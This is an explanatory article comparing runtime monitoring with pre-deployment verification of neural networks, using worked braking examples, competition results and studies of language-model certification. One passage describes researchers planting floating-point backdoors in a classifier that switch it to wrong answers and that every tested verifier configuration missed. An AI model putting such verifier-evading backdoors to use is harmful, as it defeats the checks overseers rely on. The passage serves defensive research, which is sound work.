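# Runtime verification of neural networks, and whether it scales better than verification before deployment

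## What it means to verify a neural network before use and during use

Runtime verification of a neural network means checking a stated property on the inputs, internal activations, outputs or actions that occur while the network is in use, and reacting when a check fails. Static verification means proving before deployment that the network satisfies the property for every input in a stated set. Both methods address the problem that a network learns its behaviour from training examples, so engineers cannot tell what it will do by reading its code. Whether runtime verification scales better may depend on whether scale means the size of the network or the number of times people use it.

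### The network and the specification

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind of neural network, is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed when the network is used.

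A toy network controls when a car brakes. Its inputs are the distance d to an obstacle, in tens of metres, and the closing speed v, in tens of metres per second. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2v − d) and h₂ = ReLU(d − 3), and one output, y = h₁ − h₂, and the car brakes when y is above zero. At 20 m and 15 m/s, the hidden neurons give 1 and 0, so y = 1 and the car brakes. At 40 m and the same speed, they give 0 and 1, so y = −1 and the car does not brake. A camera network does the same kind of calculation with pixels as inputs and millions of weights.

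A specification is a precise statement of a property, such as "For every distance up to 20 m and every closing speed from 10 to 30 m/s, y is above zero". "The car brakes in time" is too vague. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues distinguish the specification, which is a text, from the property, which is the set of behaviours the text describes. A text in English can leave it unclear which property it describes.

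### All inputs, or this one

| | Static verification | Runtime verification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the property hold for all x in a set X? | Does it hold for the x, or the trace, now observed? |
| Time | Before deployment | During use |
| Reach of a "yes" | Every input in X, tried or untried | The case observed |
| Cost | Once for each network and property | At every use |

For the toy network, the static question can be answered by hand. Up to 20 m, h₂ is zero, so y depends only on 2v − d, which is smallest at the lowest speed and the longest distance. At 10 m/s and 20 m it equals 0, so y = 0 and the car does not brake. The specification is therefore false, and the counterexample is in one corner of the input set, where a tester might never have looked. If the specification starts at 11 m/s instead, the smallest value of y is 0.2, and that one calculation proves the property for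 infinitely many inputs. A runtime check at 12 m and 18 m/s computes y = 2.4 and shows that the property holds for that input, but it does not reveal the failure at 10 m/s and 20 m.

Larger networks need software, called a verifier, to produce the proof. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier with three possible answers: proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. The inconclusive answer is characteristic of an incomplete verifier. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that incomplete verifiers are faster but may return "unknown" even when the property holds.

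Runtime verification is, in a formal sense, easier than verification before deployment. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares the two for finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts a given string is complete for the class NLOGSPACE. Deciding whether one automaton accepts every string that another accepts is complete for PSPACE, a strictly harder class. Neural networks differ from automata but show the same asymmetry. Evaluating one input takes one pass through the layers, while the set X usually holds too many inputs to enumerate.

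### A braking monitor worked by hand

Many properties concern what a system does over time. These properties are evaluated on a trace, the recorded sequence of states or events from one run. A monitor is the component that observes the running system and gives a verdict on whether it meets the specification.

Suppose a specification requires braking to start within 2 steps whenever an obstacle is reported within 20 m. Building a monitor for this requirement first means deciding exactly what it means. Here we take it to mean that a report at step t sets a deadline at step t + 2, so the brake must be on at step t, t + 1 or t + 2. The monitor only has to remember the earliest open deadline, and it clears its memory whenever the brake is on.

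| Step | Reported distance | Brake | Earliest open deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 m | off | none | not yet violated |
| 2 | 19 m | off | step 4 | not yet violated |
| 3 | 16 m | on | none | not yet violated |
| 4 | 27 m | off | none | not yet violated |
| 5 | 18 m | off | step 7 | not yet violated |
| 6 | 15 m | off | step 7 | not yet violated |
| 7 | 11 m | off | missed | violated |
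| 8 | 7 m | on | none | violated |

At step 6 the car has ignored two reports, but braking at step 7 would still satisfy the specification, so a verdict of "violated" would be premature. The car does not brake at step 7, which makes the violation permanent, and braking hard at step 8 does not change the verdict. Under the rule Leucker and Schallhart call impartiality, a monitor must not give a final verdict while some continuation of the trace would lead to a different one. Under the rule they call anticipation, it must give the final verdict as soon as every continuation leads to it.

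The monitor can never output "satisfied", because any clean trace, however long, might continue with an obstacle at 15 m and three steps without braking. A million clean kilometres are good statistical evidence about the car, but they are not proof, so the verdict is the same as it was at step 1.

This is characteristic of a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, credit the informal idea to Leslie Lamport and the formal version to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. In the formal version, whenever a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run already proves the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can refute it. For example, a monitor can confirm that "the car eventually comes to a stop" once the car stops,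 but until then it cannot rule out that the car will stop at the next step.

A monitor can neither confirm nor refute some specifications. Without its 2-step limit, the braking rule would read "whenever an obstacle is reported within 20 m, braking eventually starts". No finite trace can refute this rule, because braking may still start at the next step, or confirm it, because a later report may go unanswered forever. Amjad and colleagues analyse the same form with requests and acknowledgements and conclude that a monitor for it is useless. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that every sufficiently expressive specification language contains properties that no monitor can check, and Leucker and Schallhart find that the request-and-acknowledge pattern is common in practice. They describe a logic with two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false", in which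 the verdict is "presumably false" whenever a request is pending. These verdicts carry no guarantee and may change as the trace grows, so for a braking system it is better to restore the deadline.

For some properties, however, a monitor can reach either final verdict. "The wheels do not turn until the self-test has finished" becomes permanently false if the wheels turn too early, and permanently true if the test finishes before they have turned. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues give a different, machine-checked proof. If an engineer wants the car to brake within 2 steps and eventually stop, a monitor can at least detect violations of the 2-step deadline.

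The discussion so far assumes that the reported distance is correct. If the camera network misses a pedestrian at 15 m and reports a clear road, no deadline starts, and "not yet violated" remains the correct verdict on the specification as written. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, regard this as the distinctive difficulty of monitoring perception. In many systems a monitor can measure the true state, but during a drive it has no ground truth about whether an object is there. Perception monitors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between two sensors, a detected object that moves in a physically impossible way or appears and disappears between frames, or unusual activations inside the network. Another sign is an input unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution, though Cheng and colleagues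 concede that the field defines this term ambiguously.

A monitor that relies on indirect signs can make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of failures that it does not flag. Liu and colleagues tried one such check on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 100 images of each kind. The check rejected 3% of the images that the network had classified correctly and 75% of the ordinary images it had misclassified, so its false alarm rate was 3% and its miss rate was 25%.

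### Properties that compare several runs

A network has local robustness at a given input if its decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, write the condition at an input x as

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where ε is the stated distance and class(f(x)) is the network's decision on x.

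The toy network lacks this property at 20 m and 11 m/s. At that input y = 0.2 and the car brakes, but at 21 m and 10 m/s y = 0 and the car does not brake. The record of the first run does not show this difference. Athavale and colleagues define a network's trace as the values entering and leaving each layer, and in a deterministic network the input determines all of them. One run therefore covers only one point in the neighbourhood, and the monitor has to query the network again at other points.

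A monitor can refute local robustness by finding one neighbour of the input that gets a different answer, but it can't prove robustness by testing neighbours one at a time, because there are infinitely many. To get a proof, it has to run a static verifier on the neighbourhood of the live input. Liu and colleagues propose this because robustness proved around the images in a test set gives no guarantee for an image outside it. The static verifier then runs during use, on a very small set X that changes with each input.

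Properties that relate several traces are called hyperproperties. Athavale and colleagues classify local robustness as an ordinary safety property instead, as does *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). The reference input x is fixed, so its answer is a constant, and a single run on a neighbouring input that gives a different answer is enough to violate the property. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) likewise treats the fixed reference point as what makes a specification local. Global robustness makes the same demand of every pair of inputs, so showing a violation takes two runs. The distinction matters little to someone building a monitor, because watching one run cannot prove either property.

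A useful classifier also cannot satisfy global robustness taken literally, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the border between two classes, with neighbours on the other side. Athavale and colleagues relax the property by requiring similar inputs to get the same answer only where the network is confident of at least one of the two answers. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) instead defines robustness as a property of the run, which is robust if no two similar inputs in its sequence of decisions received dissimilar outputs. The monitor stores past decisions and compares each new one with them, so it needs no extra queries to the network.

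Comparing a model's outputs on similar recorded inputs suits a bank that wants to know whether it has treated two similar applicants differently. A pair that violates the robustness requirement proves that the model is not globally robust, but a sequence without such a pair doesn't prove that it is. The comparison needs a similar case on file, so it raises no alarm when a car meets a doctored road sign and has no near-identical input earlier in its record.

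### Observing, warning and intervening

Under Leucker and Schallhart's strict definition, runtime verification only detects violations, and reacting to them is a further step. Bartocci and colleagues report that some researchers take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to be passive, but that the community has not agreed on this. Asking what happens after the verdict is more useful than settling the terminology.

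A monitor that observes writes "violated" into a log at step 7, and an engineer reads it later. It can also run offline on a recording of the drive, where speed hardly matters. A monitor that warns sends the verdict to a driver or a supervising program, which then has to act on it. A monitor that intervenes changes the system's behaviour itself, by suppressing an output or handing over to a fallback, a simpler response (such as full braking) or controller that takes over when a check fails.

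Each of these leaves the monitor less time to respond. Cheng and colleagues use a driving camera at ten frames a second as a realistic example. If each frame is one step, the 2 steps of the braking rule last 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. That delay is acceptable for a log, but a monitor that intervenes is already late if it waits for "violated", so it should apply the brake itself at the deadline. It may also have to pause the system while it decides. Bartocci and colleagues describe synchronous monitoring, in which the system waits for the monitor after every event, and asynchronous monitoring, in which the system keeps running. Asynchronous monitoring usually adds less overhead but may detect violations later. A bug that would only spoil the log in a logging monitor can make an intervening monitor stop a car on an empty motorway. Bartocci and colleagues count the monitor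 among the components that the rest of the system relies on, which is one reason researchers prefer to generate monitors automatically from specifications.

### Origins, and the difference from testing

Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an automatic technique that examines every possible execution of a model of a system. The number of states to examine grows rapidly with the size of the system, and the model may differ from the program that actually runs. Runtime verification kept model checking's formal specification languages but applied them to single executions of the real system, so it needed no model. Early work at NASA's Ames Research Center checked Java programs this way. Bartocci and colleagues trace the community under its present name to a 2001 workshop, which became a conference in 2010, and add that monitoring itself is much older. Engineers built the method for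 conventional software, often for cases where they lacked the source code of a library or a precise description of the environment, and later applied it to neural networks.

Testing also checks only some executions, but the tester chooses the inputs in advance and commonly writes down the expected output for each. A monitor takes whatever inputs arrive and checks them against a general specification. Leucker and Schallhart suggest that monitors left in the finished product amount to "testing forever", which makes the method complete in the sense that it checks every execution that takes place. However, a monitor finds a missed braking deadline when the car is already on the road with the obstacle 11 m ahead, whereas a test finds it on the test track.

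## Finding out how much can be proved before deployment

The hand calculation for the braking network was easy because one hidden neuron stayed at zero for every input in the set. In most networks some neurons are on for part of the input set and off for the rest, and a verifier has to cover both cases. Two hidden neurons are enough to show how verifiers do this and why the computation becomes large.

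### Bounds and splits on two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and output y = h₁ + h₂. The property to verify is that y is at most 1. It holds because y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer.

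| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Over the whole range, the method proves only that y is at most 2, so the result is inconclusive. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), calls such errors "stupid mistakes" but adds that the approach works well in practice. Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the error. On each half, one neuron is zero and y is at most 1, so the two results together prove the property.

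Repeating this is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and computes bounds for each one. If the bounds prove the property there, it drops the subproblem. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and puts both parts back on the list. When the list is empty, the property is proved. For ReLU networks the process can always finish, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, and linear programming then gives the exact answer.

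A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The example has two undecided neurons and therefore four possible cases. A single split was enough because "both on" never occurs and "both off" occurs only at x = 0. Large networks can be verified only because bounds decide most neurons before any splitting, and one split often decides several others.

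Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1 the ReLU curve lies below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and likewise h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without a split. But linear bounds can be loose. At x = 0 the first one allows h₁ to be 0.5 when its true value is 0, and in a deep network the error in each layer's bounds carries into later layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound, and ran them on graphics processors, which can bound thousands of subproblems at a time.

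### What NP-completeness rules out

Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier *Reluplex*. The reason is that a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose the inputs a, b and c stand for true (1) or false (0). For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such neuron for every clause of a long formula, and the sum is zero exactly when all the clauses are true. To rule out input values such as 0.5, the network also computes ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether some input makes all these quantities zero therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

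It follows that no sound and complete verifier can settle every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, unless P = NP. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count this among the main disadvantages of complete methods. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to verify, and it doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers. One competition benchmark has 100 networks built from logical formulas in much this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools settled all 100, though a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

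*Reluplex* took advantage of the difference between worst and typical cases. It extends the simplex method of linear programming by letting a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations as it goes and splits a neuron only when repairs are not enough. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many cases need no split. The 2017 test used a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks have 300 neurons and five inputs each. Verification then took from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

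NP-completeness also makes one answer easier to check than the other. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but they usually have to trust the tool when it reports that a property is proved. The competition's rules therefore require a tool that claims a violation to produce the violating input when another tool disagrees. The organisers also want tools to output checkable proofs, but describe that as a longer-term goal.

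### What verifiers settled in 2026

An instance in the competition is one network, one specification and one time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits, which can total up to six hours across all its instances. Each team picks one of three similarly priced cloud machines. A correct answer earns 10 points whether it is a proof or a counterexample, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

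The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 93.8%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, so more than a third of its answers were counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 and received no penalty. Most of the difficulty lies in the proofs, as the results of SuperSimple show. This deliberately minimal entry searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs.

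Going by the results for each benchmark, 199 of the 209 instances that the winner left unsettled come from six benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers. On most of the others, including those for aircraft advisories, malware detection, database systems and small controllers, the winner settled every instance or all but one.

Implementations of theoretically sound methods were not always sound. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. Agate received 955, NeuralSAT 94, and the winner one. Many of Agate's penalties were due to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner's penalty came on a benchmark whose proposers had planted counterexamples that ordinary search rarely finds. On other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer to the hardest instances, so a false "proved" can go unnoticed.

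It is hard to read a trend from these figures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, which α,β-CROWN also won. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks. A set of instances reserved for year-to-year comparison is still only an idea.

### Selected instances and whole test sets

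The winner's 93.8% is not an estimate of the share of properties that a verifier could settle for networks in actual use. People choose the instances to separate good tools from bad ones, and some of their choices lower the success rate. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the proposers removed images that plain linear bounds could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Other choices raise the rate. The object detector in the competition has a much smaller backbone than the original, and the proposers of the database benchmark reshaped their networks to suit verifiers. SafeNLP, a set of small text classifiers, also dominates the raw count. The winner settled all 1,080 of its instances, and without them the winner's rate falls to 90.9%.

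The work behind another of the benchmarks gives a better estimate for convolutional image classifiers produced by certified training, which adjusts the weights to make a verifier's bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without giving an answer.

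The verifier proved that a wide network for CIFAR-10 photographs is correct and robust on 60.28% of the images when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255. The queries for another 14.33% timed out, so the true figure lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For a narrower version of the same network, the verifier proved 66.04% and timed out on 6.58%, which puts the true figure between 66.04% and 72.62%. The ranges overlap, so an engineer who must pick the more robust network cannot tell which it is.

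Kaulen then drew 60 benchmark instances from these queries, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. The competition winner settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, while the same family of verifier had settled 95% of the full set. The networks were the same, and the difference came from the time limits and the selection of instances.

Certified training is the main attempt to reduce the computation proofs need by changing the network instead of the verifier. Albarghouthi's textbook describes a theoretical result that supports it. The network an engineer wants can be approximated by one whose interval bounds are precise enough for verification, though that network would probably have to be exponentially large. In practice, certified training reduces accuracy. At a pixel change of 8/255, the two CIFAR-10 networks classify only about 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier can certify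 about 35%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), find that progress at larger pixel changes has stalled, with older methods still among the best. They want the field to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, and to stop raising time limits to certify a few more images.

### What limits the size of a proof

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size, but the competition results do not follow it closely.

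| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
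| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

Adding parameters slows each pass of bound propagation, and widening a layer can add undecided neurons. In Kaulen's study, the wider CIFAR-10 network had more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one at 2/255, but almost the same number at 8/255. The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters or fewer to 138 million in VGG16, an image classifier. The winner proved all 18 of VGG16's properties, with an average of 20 minutes available for each, but 18 is a small sample and some of the properties allow only one pixel to change.

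**Width of the input set.** A lattice network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs, so a verifier can cut its input square into small tiles. Several tools settled every instance over the entire square from −2 to 2 in both directions, although sparse weights also helped. Halving the range of every input once gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 64 for six and 2³⁰⁷² for a small photograph. For images, verifiers therefore split neurons instead, and the benchmarks stay very close to a given image. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than the camera would move as the robot drove around a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties.

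The only benchmark designed around properties of a complete state space is the one for safety certificates. A certificate is a small network that marks which states of a controlled system are safe. The verifier must show that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked region after entering it. An engineer would want these guarantees for a car, but the systems in the benchmark have only two to six state variables. The winning verifier proved six of the twelve certificates correct and refuted the other six.

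One way to avoid wide inputs is to put an image generator in front of the network. In a benchmark on taxiing aircraft, the generator turns four numbers into the camera image that the controller receives. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's position across the taxiway and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the environment. The verifier then works with four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 instances. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to argue that the real camera produces the same ones.

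**Type of layer.** A ReLU has two straight pieces, so one split makes it exactly linear on each side. Transformers use attention layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input and pass the results through an exponential function. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, it puts a × a between −1 and 1, though a square is never negative. Splitting reduces the error but never makes the layer linear. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters (VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many), and the winner settled 61.5% of their instances. That percentage is low partly because the easy images were removed.

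Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm it, because its proposers removed the images with known counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

How much can be proved depends partly on the kind of property. A property that compares two runs or two networks requires a verifier to analyse two copies at once, whereas local robustness requires only one. The competition's specification language could not express such comparisons until a new version in 2026. Two extended-track benchmarks on ACAS Xu use only the new version, and the winner settled all 100 of their instances, but these networks have only 300 neurons each. Whether the property is true matters just as much. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, whose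 weights are restricted to −1 and +1, mainly because at least 36 of the 45 properties are false.

### Real numbers and deployed code

The bounds so far describe a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. A neuron adds many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

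Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. To show that this gap can be exploited, they added a few neurons to a small classifier of handwritten digits. The neurons compute sums like the ones above, and the result switches the network between normal behaviour and wrong answers. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on the same graphics processor with the same library, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten.

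They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Every configuration missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of those that depend on the order of addition. That second backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments they tested, though, so the failure to catch it is still theoretical. All of these networks are the work of an attacker who knows how the verifier and the deployment differ, so the results matter most to a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. An ordinary network is at risk mainly where its output is very close to the limit, as with the braking network at 20 m and 10 m/s, where y is exactly 0 and the slightest rounding error could apply the brake.

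Practical soundness is possible if the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses that order and the same rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard in itself. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as an alternative. A proof therefore applies to a network together with its hardware and software, and it may no longer hold if the graphics processor changes.

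The competition's organisers faced the same gap when judging counterexamples. In earlier editions, they accepted inputs that fell outside the specification's limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the input set, so one tool could correctly prove a property on the original set while another correctly refuted it on the larger one. Since 2026, inputs have had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on them in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in cases very close to the limit can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

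### How far proofs reach into language models

The competition includes a text benchmark called SafeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the smallest box that contains the known rewordings of a sentence. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. These proofs don't cover the language model, because they start from the 30 numbers it produces.

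Two groups at the Technical University of Munich have studied the internal parts of models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which words each word draws information from. They ask whether a head still draws most on the same word when the numbers that represent the words shift slightly. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, they proved this for one head on all 60 test sentences for shifts of up to 0.0005. For a second head, to which earlier research had assigned the same role, they could prove it on only 1.7% of the sentences. First-layer results of this kind rely entirely on mathematical bounds.

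Zhang and colleagues also report results across all the layers, which they believe to be the first at this size. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certify 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the true share could be more than twice as high. The inputs are short, since the 8,192 numbers that vary correspond to eight words or word fragments. The shifts, of 0.001 to 0.002, are also tiny. The group calculates that they are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one fragment by another, so a neighbourhood of that size contains no other sentence.

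"Certified" also means less than "proved" here. The method carries bounds from layer to layer by treating the layers as nearly linear and adding an allowance for the error. The group estimates this allowance from samples and multiplies the estimate by 1.5 or 2. A guaranteed allowance exists, but on a small test transformer the sampled one was at most 1.33% of it, so using the guaranteed one would probably certify far less. A search over 450 combinations of sample and shift found no counterexample, which is good evidence but not proof.

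In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify GPT-2 and other open language models one layer at a time. Researchers often explain a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose neurons have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff compute a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in can deviate from the layer it represents when input words are replaced with synonyms. These limits cannot be combined into a guarantee for the whole model, because each layer's input set comes from activations collected at that layer rather than from bounds on the previous layer. They write that their verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", which is one argument for checking a language model's actual outputs.

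As of late 2026, the largest language-model result is the one for GPT-2 medium if sampled allowances count, and a property of single layers if they don't. Neither result covers what the model writes. Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because many of the properties people want to prove are false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym, their mildest rewording, changed the model's predicted next word in 21% of cases.

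## Deciding whether to move the check to runtime

When no verifier can prove a property, an engineer can narrow the property, retrain the network until a verifier copes with it, or leave the network alone and check the property on each case during use. The argument for checking during use has four premises:

1. No verifier can prove the property of a large network for every input in advance.
2. A monitor can check the property on each case as it arises.
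3. The cost of that check need not grow with the size of the network.
4. The system has a safe response when the check fails.

If all four premises hold for a system, its network can grow a thousandfold without making the safety argument harder. But researchers who favour runtime checks rely on different premises, and their proposals check very different things.

### Repaired networks and guards

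Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, suspect that static verification may never scale to real-world networks. They also say that a failed verification leaves the engineer with no easy fix, because retraining is expensive and may produce another faulty network. Their method runs a verifier on the whole input set. If the proof fails, it splits the set and tries each part. In a part it can't split further, it finds the neuron that contributes most to a counterexample, adjusts that neuron's output, and repeats this until the verifier proves the property for that part. At runtime, a gate looks up which part an input belongs to and sends it to the repaired copy for that part, or to the original network if the part needed no repair.

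In 587 repair tasks on collision-avoidance networks and image classifiers, the method succeeded 95 to 98% of the time, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals in 97.5% of cases. Only the lookup happens at runtime. A static verifier still provides the guarantee for each part, so the method can't handle a network too large for the verifier.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. A commercial aircraft should suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another n hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, to show that an aircraft is safe enough. For conventional software, engineers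 close most of this gap by examining the design. If they are then 95% confident that the system has no faults, they can use n hours without failure to predict about 10n more. Nobody understands the inside of a neural network well enough to have that confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust the network as little as possible and to pair it with a guard, a simpler component that checks the system's behaviour against a safety property and triggers a remedy when the check fails. In one of their examples, a learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft. A conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays inside a permitted block of airspace, and a conventional guidance system overrides the controller if the aircraft leaves it.

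The braking network, which failed its specification in one corner of the input set, shows why this can work. Suppose an engineer adds a guard that applies the brake at every distance up to 20 m and every closing speed from 10 to 30 m/s, whatever the network computes. The guarded car meets the specification for every input. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would be just as short for a network with a billion of them. The engineer still needs a proof before deployment, but it only has to cover the guard.

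This proof assumes that the guard receives the true distance. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning for perception or action. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the system is "unassuredly guarded", and the proof covers only the reported distance. They still see some value in such a guard as a second line of defence. If the main system and the guard each failed independently once in 10,000 demands, both would fail together once in 100 million. However, they know of no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent, and a scene that is hard for one perception system may well be hard for the other.

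### Bengio's bound on the harm of one action

Many harms don't reduce to limits on distance and speed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating an upper bound on the probability that each action an AI system is about to take will cause harm, and rejecting the action if the bound is too high. The paper argues that checking the safety of one answer is more likely to be tractable than verifying safety across an astronomical number of possible inputs.

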